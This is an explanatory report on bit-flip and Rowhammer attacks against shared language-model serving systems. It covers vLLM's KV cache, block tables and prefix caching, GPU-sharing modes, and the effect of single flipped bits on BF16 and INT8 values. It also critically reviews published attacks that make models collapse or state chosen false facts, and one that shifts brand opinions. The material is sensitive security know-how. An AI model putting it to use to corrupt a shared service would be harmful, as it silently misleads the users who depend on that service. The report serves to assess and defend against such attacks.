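# Bit-flip attacks on shared machine-learning services

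## Shared inference services, memory and bit flips

A bit-flip attack changes single bits in a computer's memory, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, in places where the attacker has no permission to write. In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider runs a trained model on its own or rented hardware, and users send it requests over a network. These services are a possible target because providers save money by sharing resources among customers. One loaded copy of a model serves many users, and some clouds run several customers' programs on the same graphics processor (GPU) or server. A customer who can flip a bit that other people's answers depend on may change those answers, quite possibly without causing an error message.

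Bits also flip by accident, because of faulty chips or stray radiation. When a stored or computed value is wrong but raises no error, engineers call it silent data corruption. An attacker wants to cause the same corruption deliberately and in a useful place, which is much harder. How much harder depends on which data the service keeps in a single copy for all users, who else can run programs on the same machine, and which memory chips it uses.

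### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone types a question into a medical chatbot built on a large language model. The text goes to the provider's serving software, commonly the open-source program vLLM. According to the hosting company Infomaniak, the request enters a vLLM server process, a scheduler picks it up, the software gives it some GPU memory, the GPU runs the model, and a token (a word or piece of a word) goes back to the user. The loop then repeats for the next token.

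Before passing a user's text to the model, the service usually adds a fixed opening, called a system prompt, and markers that show who is speaking. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlockJack* that these additions are the same for every user of the service, so two requests differ mostly in what the users typed. The scheduler takes requests from the queue, by default in order of arrival, and hands them to a worker, the program that runs the model. The worker handles requests from different users in one batch.

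The model processes a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input and computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each token. It uses these to take earlier text into account when processing later tokens. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires the keys and values of every token before it, so the software stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time.

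vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks of fixed size, typically 16 tokens each. The blocks of one request can lie far apart in memory, so the software needs a record of where they are. As Ubicloud, a cloud company, explains, the scheduler has a cache manager allocate the blocks and attaches their numbers to each request. The record is the block table, with one row for each active request. To find the keys and values for position p in a text, with B tokens to a block, the software looks up entry ⌊p/B⌋ in the request's row and then goes to place p mod B inside the block whose number it finds there. For position 37 and blocks of 16, that means entry 2 and place 5. If entry 2 holds the number 812, the model reads place 5 of block 812. A wrong number in the table can still be the number of a real block, and that block may hold another user's text.

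Some blocks serve many requests at once. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes how vLLM does this through prefix caching, which has been on by default since version 0.6.0. When requests begin with the same text, vLLM computes the keys and values for that text once and lets all the requests read them. It finds matches by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint, so only an exact match from the first token onwards counts. The system prompt in the paper's tests had about 103 tokens, enough to fill six blocks of 16, with the remaining seven tokens sharing a seventh block with the start of each user's question. Only the six full blocks, called prefix blocks, are reliably common to all requests.

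vLLM keeps a prefix block while any request is using it, and afterwards until it needs the space, when it discards the least recently used blocks first. The block for a popular system prompt may therefore stay in memory indefinitely. vLLM never rewrites a finished block, but this is a software convention, and the GPU memory remains writable. Operators can add a "salt", an extra value in the fingerprint, so that different groups of users no longer share blocks, but the GPU must then compute the same opening again for each group.

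A running copy of a model holds at least four things only once, however many people use it: the weights, the cached prefix blocks, the serving code and the block table. The weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's outputs, are the largest. A model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each takes 26 gigabytes, about two thirds of the memory of a 40-gigabyte NVIDIA A100, which is too much to load separately for each user. A changed weight is used in every request that the copy processes, while a changed prefix block is used only in requests that begin with the corresponding text. The serving code, the instructions that the processors execute, handles everyone's requests, and how many of them a flip there affects depends on which instruction it hits. Each row of the block table belongs to one request, and a flip in a row can make that request read someone else's cached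 text.

These are not all stored in the same memory. Wang and colleagues (the block-table study) found that an older component of vLLM keeps the table in the server's main memory and copies the active rows to the GPU before each step. Its successor, the default for most models since version 0.25, keeps the table on the GPU. An attack on the table would therefore need a fault in main memory if the installation uses the older component, and in GPU memory if it uses the newer one. Larger services also divide requests among several copies of the same model, called replicas, and a flip in one replica does not affect the others.

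### Three levels of sharing

Writers on cloud security call a service "multi-tenant" in at least three situations, and the risk differs a great deal between them.

In the most familiar kind of shared inference service, many users send requests to one model. One program holds all their texts in its memory, and only the serving software keeps them separate. None of these users runs their own code on the machine.

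A second kind of sharing puts the programs of several customers on one GPU. Time-slicing, one of three main ways to do this, lets the programs take turns. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for operators of machine clusters, it provides no memory or fault isolation between the programs. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives the same warning and recommends the method for programs that leave the GPU idle much of the time, such as inference services that wait between requests. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, however, states that time-slicing isolates address spaces at the software level.

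Two programs can have separate address spaces and still share memory chips. An address space is a private numbering of memory locations, and a program has no number for a location that belongs to another program, so its ordinary reads and writes stay within its own memory. But the data of both programs is stored in the same chips, perhaps in neighbouring rows of cells, and separate address spaces do not stop a fault that spreads between physical neighbours.

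NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs use the GPU at once. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that each program has its own address space, but a fatal error in one takes down the others on the same GPU. Normally, all the programs must belong to the same operating-system user. A multi-user mode lifts that restriction, but NVIDIA tells operators to make sure first that isolation between users "can be safely disregarded". A provider that used this mode to run unrelated customers' programs together would be going against that guidance.

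Hardware partitioning is much stricter. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, divides one GPU into up to seven parts. According to NVIDIA, each part has its own route through the memory system, including the cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the memory chips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) argue in *GPUHammer* that this would stop their attack, because two customers' data would no longer be in the same memory bank. They base this on the design and left experiments on partitioned GPUs to later work.

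Even so, Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* advises against such partitions for untrusted programs on its Kubernetes service, without giving a reason. One possible reason is that programs in containers on the same machine share an operating system, however well the GPU separates them. Google Cloud also recommends time-slicing or the Multi-Process Service inside each partition for operators who want to use the GPU as fully as possible, but customers placed together in one partition lose the benefit of partitioning because they share memory again.

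The remaining case is virtual machines that share a host. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the others. Two customers can each have their own GPU and still have their data in the same main memory. That memory also holds the model service's code and, on some installations, the block table. In their threat model, Wang and colleagues assume that the hypervisor and operating system work correctly, and that the fault occurs in the hardware beneath them.

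### Users who send text and tenants who run code

An API user only sends requests to a model and cannot run code on its hardware. A tenant runs code on hardware that other customers also use. An API user can influence which text enters the cache, how long an answer runs and when a request arrives, but cannot choose which memory locations the machine reads or how fast it reads them.

The published attacks need that control. In Lin and colleagues' work, the attacker runs their own programs on the victim's GPU with ordinary user rights. OSG, an organisation that pools computing capacity for researchers, reports in an advisory (2026) that a newer attack also requires the ability to run crafted programs on a susceptible GPU. In Wang and colleagues' work, the attacker needs both roles at once, sending normal requests to place their own text in the service's cache and running a program on the same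 physical machine to cause the fault.

The literature uses "tenant" loosely. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's scenario, tenants submit requests that share a system prompt, and the adversary is "a co-located tenant" who flips bits in GPU memory. Submitting requests to a chatbot does not give someone the ability to flip bits in its memory. A service with a million API users may have no tenant on its hardware except the provider.

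The distinction between the two is based on present attacks and could change. Lin and colleagues mention an older attack, ThrowHammer, that caused bit flips over a network, so distance alone does not protect memory. ThrowHammer relied on network hardware with direct access to memory, and text requests to a language model provide no comparable access.

API users can cause trouble in other ways, such as by hiding instructions in text that the model will read or preparing cached entries that later requests pick up by mistake. Wang and colleagues separate these attacks from fault attacks because these attacks pass through the service's interface, where the provider can filter inputs or use better fingerprints. A bit flip bypasses the interface, so inspecting the incoming text would not reveal it.

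### How one row of memory disturbs another

Almost all of this data is in DRAM, the working memory of computers and GPUs. A DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller has to renew, or refresh, it regularly. Lin and colleagues describe the layout of GDDR6, a kind of memory common in workstation GPUs. Cells form rows of one to two kilobytes, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read even a few bytes, the chip has to open, or activate, the entire row and copy it into a buffer. The controller refreshes each row at least once every 16 or 32 milliseconds.

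Rowhammer is a side effect of activation. Each time the chip opens a row, it slightly disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows and makes them lose charge a little faster. Refresh normally restores the charge before this causes an error. But if a program causes enough activations between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip later reads the wrong bit. The program can cause this using only legal accesses to its own rows.

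Newer chips are often easier to disturb. In measurements compiled by Lin and colleagues, the number of activations needed for a first flip fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power type. HBM2, an early generation of the stacked memory used in the largest data-centre GPUs, needed around 20,000. In 2025, Lin and colleagues became the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card.

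Lasers, electromagnetic pulses and sudden voltage changes can also flip bits. But Wang and colleagues note that a laser attack usually requires opening the chip, a pulse has to come from close by, and tampering with the voltage may require privileged control of the machine. Rowhammer requires only software, which is why it dominates research on rented hardware.

Manufacturers have built a countermeasure called target row refresh into the chips. The chip tracks which rows are opened unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before they can lose a bit. But it has limited room for this tracking and misses some busy rows. Researchers have bypassed target row refresh in DDR4 and in some DDR5 memory. Newer standards include stricter methods, such as a separate activation counter for each row, but Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used them in 2025.

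Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs a bit flip after it has happened. The memory stores extra bits with each small group of data bits. If one bit in the group changes, the extra bits show which one, and the hardware corrects it. If two change, the hardware can detect the error but cannot repair it. If three or more change, the result may match a different valid pattern, and the hardware may pass on the wrong data or even "correct" it into something else.

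The location of the error-correcting code (ECC) matters. HBM2e, HBM3 and the newer GDDR7 have ECC inside the memory chip. On GDDR6 cards, the memory controller can provide it, but Yamamoto and Matsuura report that it is commonly off by default and that tenants can often disable it. Enabling ECC does not guarantee protection. In August 2026, University of Toronto researchers defeated it on four workstation cards, as reported in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

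### One flipped bit in a stored number

How much harm a flip does depends heavily on which bit it hits. Many current models store their weights and KV cache in BF16, a format with 16 bits for each number: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the mantissa, which gives the finer digits. Writing S, E and M for the three fields read as whole numbers, the value of an ordinary BF16 number is

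(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128).

The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2^(−1), so S is 0, E is 126 and M is 64. Changing one bit at a time gives the following.

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | about 0.754 |
| top mantissa bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| sign bit | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |
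| lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 1000000 | about 4 × 10^−20 |
| top exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

The first change is about half a percent, and a model with billions of weights may well give the same answer as before. The last change produces a number close to the largest the format can hold, so the other terms in any sum that includes it no longer affect the result. If the original value had been 1.5, the same flip would have set all eight exponent bits to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" results. Such a result tends to spread through every calculation that uses it.

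Yamamoto and Matsuura expect mantissa flips to have the least effect, sign flips more, and exponent flips the most. This is a sound rule of thumb, but the effect varies enormously between exponent bits. In the example, flipping the sign bit changes the number by 1.5, while flipping the lowest exponent bit changes it by only 0.75.

The direction of the flip also matters, because a weak memory cell typically fails in only one direction. The top exponent bit is 0 in any number with magnitude below 2, and nearly all the weights of a typical model are that small. If the cell holding that bit can only flip from 1 to 0, an attacker cannot use it to make the weight enormous.

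### What an attack on another tenant requires

One customer can change another's answers in this way only if five conditions hold at once. Most studies test some of them and assume the rest. In software fault injection, researchers change the bit with a program. This is a good way to learn what a flip would do, but it is not evidence that anyone could cause one. Many of these studies also assume ideal bit targeting, meaning that the attacker can flip whichever bit the researchers choose. Yamamoto and Matsuura state this assumption openly and do not claim a complete attack. Lin and colleagues caused real flips on a real card, but relied on documentation to establish that a cloud could place attacker and victim side by side.

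1. The memory must be vulnerable. Susceptibility varies with the type of memory, the individual chip and even the temperature, so a card's data sheet does not decide the question. OSG found NVIDIA A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards in its own inventory, which use GDDR6 like the four models with demonstrated flips, yet NVIDIA had not confirmed either as vulnerable.

2. Attacker and victim must share that memory. For the GPU attack of Lin and colleagues, their data must lie in the same bank. Time-slicing allows this, while hardware partitioning should prevent it, and so should giving each customer a whole GPU. Sharing the model is not enough.

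3. The attacker must be able to run code on the hardware. This excludes API users unless they are also tenants of the same machine.

4. A useful bit must lie in a reachable place. Weak cells are scattered and few, and the victim's data has to occupy one of them at a moment when the bit holds the value that the cell can lose. Chen, Merugu and colleagues (2023), in *AroMa*, a study of image classifiers, give their attacker full knowledge of where the weights lie. They concede that finding this out in a cloud could take prohibitively long, and that the attack works only if important weights happen to sit in rows bordering on the attacker's. For cached text, time is short as well, because a block table entry matters only while its request is running. Wang and colleagues can predict the right block number on a freshly started server. Once the server has used every block at least once, their exact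 method fails, and a flip may expose or alter the request of some unintended person, or do nothing useful.

5. Nobody must notice in time. ECC may repair the bit or record an error, and OSG passes on NVIDIA's advice to watch for such records and for unexpected GPU resets. Users will complain about gibberish, but a fluent answer with one wrong fact gives them little to go on. A damaged weight stays in use until the provider reloads the model, and a damaged prefix block until vLLM discards it, so a flip that escapes notice on the first day can go on affecting answers for as long as the service keeps running.

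## Simulated bit flips in a model's weights

Researchers have studied bit flips in a model's weights more than in any other shared data. Most simulate the flips with software fault injection and compare the model's test scores before and after.

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) raised the problem of bit flips in MLaaS models. Engineers at the time thought neural networks tolerated damage well, because deleting many weights or adding a little noise to all of them lowered accuracy only slightly. In one earlier experiment, random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. Hong and colleagues objected that such experiments measure average damage, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

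### Nineteen image classifiers and a simulated cloud

The researchers tested 19 models, ranging from small networks that read handwritten digits to standard image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers). They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1, for example from 80% to below 72%. The relative drop is (A − A′)/A, where A is the model's accuracy before the flip and A′ is its accuracy afterwards. In the eight digit-reading networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter. The same test on the largest model would have taken about 942 days, so for the bigger networks they flipped only exponent bits, and for the biggest only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 parameters.

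In 18 of the models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. In the remaining one, a digit reader with an unusual internal function, 99% were. Every model had at least one parameter in which a single flip destroyed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. A parameter counts as vulnerable even if only one of its 32 bits is dangerous. For VGG16, a widely used image classifier, Hong and colleagues therefore put the chance that one random flip does serious damage at 42.1% divided by 32, or about 1.3%.

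They then simulated a cloud in which an attacker and a victim rent virtual machines on the same host. They had first built the attack on a physical machine, but concluded that results from their own memory chips would not generalise, so they used a published database of the weak cells in 12 memory set-ups.

The study's "surgical" attacker can flip a chosen bit. In the simulation, this attacker took between one second and about 15 minutes to find a usable weak memory cell, and the study assumed that the victim's data could then be placed there. The "blind" attacker cannot control where the flips land and knows nothing about the model. This attacker seriously damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs per memory set-up. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs on the set-up with the most weak cells, but in only one of 25 on the set-up with the fewest. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the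 victim's program, so the provider would seldom have had a crash as a warning.

The blind attack is more worrying for a shared service because it requires so little of the attacker. But the simulation confined all flips to the memory of the victim's program. A real blind attacker would also flip bits in the operating system, other customers' data and unused space.

### Why most bits matter little

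A weight w multiplies an input x, and the product is one of hundreds or thousands in a sum. If a flip changes the weight by d, the sum changes by d × x. A flip in the mantissa makes d a small fraction of w, so the sum hardly changes. A flip does serious damage only if d or x is very large.

Flipping the top exponent bit produces a large d, as in the BF16 example. Hong and colleagues counted flip directions in five models, and every damaging flip went from 0 to 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks the weight towards zero, which is much like deleting it, and networks tolerate losing single weights. Many image classifiers also replace negative sums with zero, which blocks most of the damage from a weight that has become hugely negative. As a result, only about half of the parameters were vulnerable.

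The second route, a large x, exists in language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. A weight that multiplies one of these outliers strongly affects the output, so changing it by even an ordinary amount can ruin the model. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the most damaging flips in language models with these outliers.

The number format limits how large d can be. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, and about 1.7 × 10^38 in BF16, which has eight. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports the same dependence on format for faults in a model's calculations rather than its stored weights, with BF16 more fragile than FP16. In FP16, the language model Phi scored 62.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions when the fault hit the top exponent bit, and between 80.5% and 92.9%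 when it hit any other bit.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, narrows the range further. The common INT8 format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale that a group of weights shares. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.039 is stored as 10. Flipping its top bit subtracts 128, which leaves −118, or a weight of about −0.46. This is a big error for that weight, but the result is still smaller in magnitude than the group's largest weight.

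In one of the digit-recognition models, 8-bit quantization cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 49% to zero. Hong and colleagues called the approach promising, but warned that training a large model from scratch can take a week on a supercomputing cluster. Quantization has not reliably protected language models, where outliers can magnify an ordinary-sized error and attackers can combine several flips.

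### Chosen flips in language models

Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan presented the Bit-Flip Attack in October 2019. They looked for a small set of bits that do the most damage together, and tens of flips were enough to push an image classifier towards random guessing. The targets are dated now, but most later studies kept the approach of taking a complete copy of the model, finding the harmful bits offline, and assuming that an attacker can flip them.

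A few well-chosen bit flips can disable a language model, though these models at first seemed harder to break. In a 2025 experiment by Almalky and other colleagues, the small model Qwen-1.8B still told positive from negative reviews with 94% accuracy after 500 flips of sign bits. AttentionBreaker, which Sanjay Das and colleagues first released in 2024, chooses bits differently and needed only three flips in an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to *BitFlipScope* (2025), those flips cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 67.3% to zero. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.6 to about 470,000.

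Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, cut the number of flips needed to one. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With weights stored in BF16, a single flip reduced every model's score to zero on both MMLU and a review-classification test. They allowed only flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so a scan for abnormally large weights would not have detected the change.

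The 8-bit versions were somewhat harder to attack. When Guo and colleagues flipped bits only in the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three tests needed three to seven flips. But 8-bit models usually keep some small groups of numbers in BF16, and when the attack could also target those, one flip was enough in all 14 tests.

These are the best results from three runs, each measured on 100 questions. They show that such bits exist, which is enough for the study's purpose, but they are not typical outcomes. Random guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test would score 25%, so a model that scores zero has stopped giving recognisable answers.

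### Fluent wrong answers

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the model's output fluent. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to do this on five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, flipping 50 bits in the 8-bit versions and 100 in the 4-bit versions. The 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. Its perplexity rose from 19.5 to 60.4, a small increase compared with AttentionBreaker's. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii.

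Xu and colleagues' evidence for fluency is weaker than their evidence for damage. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the answers from 0 to 100, and for this model on GSM8K the rating fell only from 66 to 63. But they instructed GPT-4o to "be as generous as possible", to ignore whether the text was coherent, and to give 60 to 80 even to meaningless text with recognisable phrases. Across the five 8-bit models, ratings after the attack ranged from 52 to 76. One answer they present as natural responds to a question about the boiling point of water by saying that it is looking for an answer of around three numbers. Users would probably notice that something was wrong, though they might blame a poor model rather than an attack.

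A more selective attack changes the answers to a few questions without changing the others. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) chose two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain, and picked a false answer to each. Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters gave the chosen answers after 3 to 14 flips. Plausible false answers took far fewer flips than absurd ones. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first took one flip, while making it name "Sakiko" took eight. Making it also give an unrelated name for the mountain raised the total to 32.

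The attack's effect on the rest of the model is less clear, because the main comparison in *TFL* lacks scores from before the attack. After the flips, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 48% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured 70.9% for the undamaged model. The two studies tested slightly differently, but a gap this large suggests that the attack also damaged the model's recall of other facts.

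A model's opinions may be easier to change without side effects. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, used 12 flips to make Llama-3.2-3B favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi. The tone of its answers, as scored by another program, shifted by more than a set threshold on 85% of the test prompts. Its tone towards 14 other brands barely changed, and its perplexity on unrelated text rose by 0.06%. A provider would find this harder to detect than a collapsed model, because no standard benchmark would reveal it.

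### What the attacker must know

Most of these studies assume the attacker has a complete copy of the victim's model. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which extends the research to models that carry out tasks with software tools, also assumes the attacker knows the agent's full workflow. A complete copy is hard to get if the model is private, but anyone can download the same file if the service runs an open-weight model. Yan and colleagues add that an attacker can often identify which open model a service uses by sending it a few questions. Guo and colleagues needed only about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU to find a critical bit in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

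Providers often train an open model further on their own data, which changes the weights but may not protect much against bit flips. Developers of image classifiers often reuse the early layers of a public model unchanged, and Hong and colleagues found that every vulnerable parameter in those layers was still vulnerable in the new model.

Almalky and colleagues described a "gray-box" attack in November 2025. Their attacker knows the victim's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, and uses any public model with the same architecture to find which bits to flip. They report that 1 to 24 flips severely degraded six open models in 8-bit or 4-bit form. A single flip in the 4-bit Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 13.8 to 665 and cut its MMLU score from 39.5% to 23.5%, slightly below guessing.

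Their experiments support only part of this claim. The same positions kept working when they changed the data used to find the bits and the tasks used to measure the damage, but they did not change the victim's weights, which the attacker supposedly does not know. They also argue that companies publish their architectures in model cards. That is true of open models, but developers of the leading closed models seldom disclose the sizes of their layers.

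In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped bits one at a time in three 8-bit language models. They tested 64 bits chosen by each of several methods and counted how many flips cut a model's MMLU accuracy by at least half.

| Method that chose the 64 bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack | 0 | 3 | 44 |
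| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Llama column understates the damage done by AttentionBreaker. The undamaged Llama-2-7B scored only 47.1%, so a drop to pure guessing would be a relative loss of 47%, just short of the threshold. But 61 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips raised the model's perplexity above 1,000. The low counts for *Invisible Hands* are more reliable, since 59 of its 64 flips reduced Llama's accuracy by less than a tenth. Its method and the other two build up sets of flips, so weak single flips do not refute the original results, but an attacker who can manage only one flip has to choose the method to suit the model.

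Wang, Larson and colleagues then flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and each contain one of the three language models. The contained model's weights can differ from those of the public original. All 64 AttentionBreaker flips halved the accuracy of the Llama-based models, and at least 62 of 64 did so in the Mistral-based ones, but none did in the Gemma-based ones. Positions found in the public version can therefore work well against a modified one, at least for some model families.

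An attacker can't learn from a downloaded model which number format the provider uses, where the running copy lies in memory, or which memory cells beneath it are weak. The format matters because it affects which bits are harmful. In Qwen3-8B, Guo and colleagues found 38 single bits that ruined the MMLU score in BF16 but only two among the 8-bit weights.

### From a simulated flip to a risk

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes the software studies since the Bit-Flip Attack as assuming ideal bit targeting. This assumption gives an upper bound on severity, because an attacker who can flip only the weak cells of a real chip can do no more damage than one who can flip any bit. However, the bound is reliable only if the search finds the most damaging bits. AttentionBreaker's three flips looked like the minimum for Llama-3-8B until SBFA did the same with one.

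Experiments that target the most damaging bits don't measure how likely a random flip is to cause serious damage. Guo and colleagues found 40 single bits in the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B that, when flipped, each reduced the model to below guessing on MMLU. The model has about 237 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in six billion tries. The true number of dangerous bits may be far higher, because they tested only 100 candidates and excluded flips that produce extreme values. One in every 16 bits of a BF16 model is a top exponent bit, which can produce such values when flipped.

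Studies that flip bits at random come closer to measuring how likely a flip is to cause harm. When Yan and colleagues flipped 12 random bits instead of their 12 chosen ones, 19.3% of prompts showed a marked shift in tone, compared with 12.5% with no flips and 85% with the chosen flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on an 8-bit version of the small language model OPT-125M, with three random flips in every 10,000 bits. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. Some single bits could cause such a failure alone, but each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits, far more than any attack described here. For 8-bit models, the danger therefore depends almost entirely on which bits are flipped.

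Each additional flip an attack needs makes it less likely that all of them will succeed. Suppose that each chosen flip succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. All 14 of the flips that *TFL* needed in one Llama model would then succeed 23% of the time, and all 50 of SilentStriker's about 0.5% of the time. Some attacks may survive a few missing flips, but a failed attempt can also flip the wrong bit and expose the attacker. Xu and colleagues assume that the target is a phone or similar device without error-correcting memory, rather than a cloud service.

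Guo and colleagues did test *TFL* on real memory. They used a desktop computer with a 2012 Intel processor and two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules, and also tried one DDR4 module. A scan found about 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip, half of them in each direction. If the scan covered both DDR3 modules completely, that is roughly one bit in 12,500, and the chance that a chosen weight bit lies on a cell that can flip the right way is about one in 25,000. The attacker therefore has to move the victim's data to a suitable cell for every flip.

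The paper describes how the physical trial was done, but does not report separately how many of the chosen flips succeeded or what the physically altered models output. The trial therefore adds little to the simulated results. It also targeted a computer's main memory, whereas a service that runs its model on a GPU keeps the working copy of the weights in the GPU's own memory.

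## Simulated bit flips in cached prompts that many users share

The GPU's memory also holds the KV cache, and a single flip in the part that requests share can alter many people's answers. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured this with software fault injection in two 2026 studies. In April they counted the answers that a flip changed. In November they checked how many of the changed answers were wrong and found much less damage than the April count had suggested.

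### Why one flip reaches many requests

When a new request begins with text that is already in the cache, vLLM writes the existing blocks' numbers into the request's row of the block table. A thousand requests with the same system prompt therefore have rows that begin with the same numbers, and the GPU reads the same memory for that prompt in all of them.

vLLM recognises a cached block by the fingerprint of its text, not by the keys and values that the model computed from that text. A flip alters a stored number but leaves the text as it was, so vLLM goes on matching new requests to the damaged block. Nothing in vLLM compares the stored numbers with the ones the model first computed.

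The error disappears only when vLLM evicts the block and reuses its memory for other text. Two rules described in *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of vLLM's documentation, make this unlikely for a system prompt in steady use. A block that no request is using waits in a queue for eviction, but a new request with the same opening removes it from the queue. vLLM also queues the blocks of a finished request in reverse order, so it evicts the end of a text before the beginning.

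The people who share a prefix block are usually users of the same application. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed requests to Alibaba Cloud's language models and found that customers rarely reused each other's cached text, probably because they write their own system prompts. Most reuse came from a customer's own earlier requests, often from a program that sends the same system prompt every time. A flip in the cached prompt of a travel company's chatbot would affect that company's users, but not those of a bank that uses the same copy of the model with a different prompt.

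### What one wrong value does to an answer

In each of its layers, the model compares a new token with the stored keys, which gives every earlier token j an attention weight a_j. These weights add up to 1. The model then combines the stored values in proportion:

output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n.

If a flip changes one number in v_j by d, the corresponding number in the output changes by a_j × d. A token with an attention weight of 0.02 passes on only 2% of the error. Flipping the top mantissa bit changes a number by between a quarter and a half of its size, so the error that reaches the next step is usually small.

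A small error becomes visible only when the top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, because the error can then reverse their order. The model generates each token from the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may also change.

Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits only in the values. A wrong key instead changes the attention weights, and because these must add up to 1, the effect spreads over all the tokens. Leaving out the keys may not matter much, though. *Not All Errors Are Equal* tested flips in the keys and in the values of an ordinary, unshared cache, and the language model Phi scored 84.16% with one and 84.28% with the other on ARC, a set of school science questions.

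### The April study

The main experiment had 2,400 trials, 30 for each combination of 16 bit positions and five group sizes. In each trial, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent a group of 2 to 32 requests to Qwen3-8B and recorded the answers. They then flipped one bit, sent the same requests again and compared the answers. Every request began with the same system prompt, followed by a question from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

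The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most likely token, and stopped each answer after 128 tokens. In 60 trials without a flip, every answer was the same both times, so the flips must have caused the later differences. For each trial, they chose which bit position to flip but picked the value at random from the roughly 3.5 million in the six prefix blocks.

They sorted the trials by how many answers changed and how much text the old and new answers shared. A trial counted as a collapse if every answer changed and the average overlap was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new answers in these trials were typically strings of repeated tokens.

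| Flipped bit | Answers changed, on average | Collapses in 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 |
| top mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 |
| sign bit | 45.9% | 0 |
| lowest exponent bit | 45.0% | 0 |
| fourth-highest exponent bit | 49.9% | 1 |
| third-highest exponent bit | 56.9% | 24 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 |
| top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 |

Fewer than 1% of trials collapsed at 13 of the 16 positions: the sign bit, all seven mantissa bits and the lower five exponent bits. Flips there changed between a fifth and a half of the answers but left them readable. In one answer, for example, the suggested names for an atom in a picture changed from hydrogen or helium to hydrogen or oxygen, which are just as good.

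The definition of a collapse could miss a trial in which only some of the answers turned into gibberish. This can't have happened often, because the average overlap with the original answers stayed at 0.80 or higher at all 13 positions. The size of the group made no significant difference to the share of answers that changed. It was between 44% and 47% whether 2 or 32 requests ran together, so doubling the number of requests about doubled the number of changed answers.

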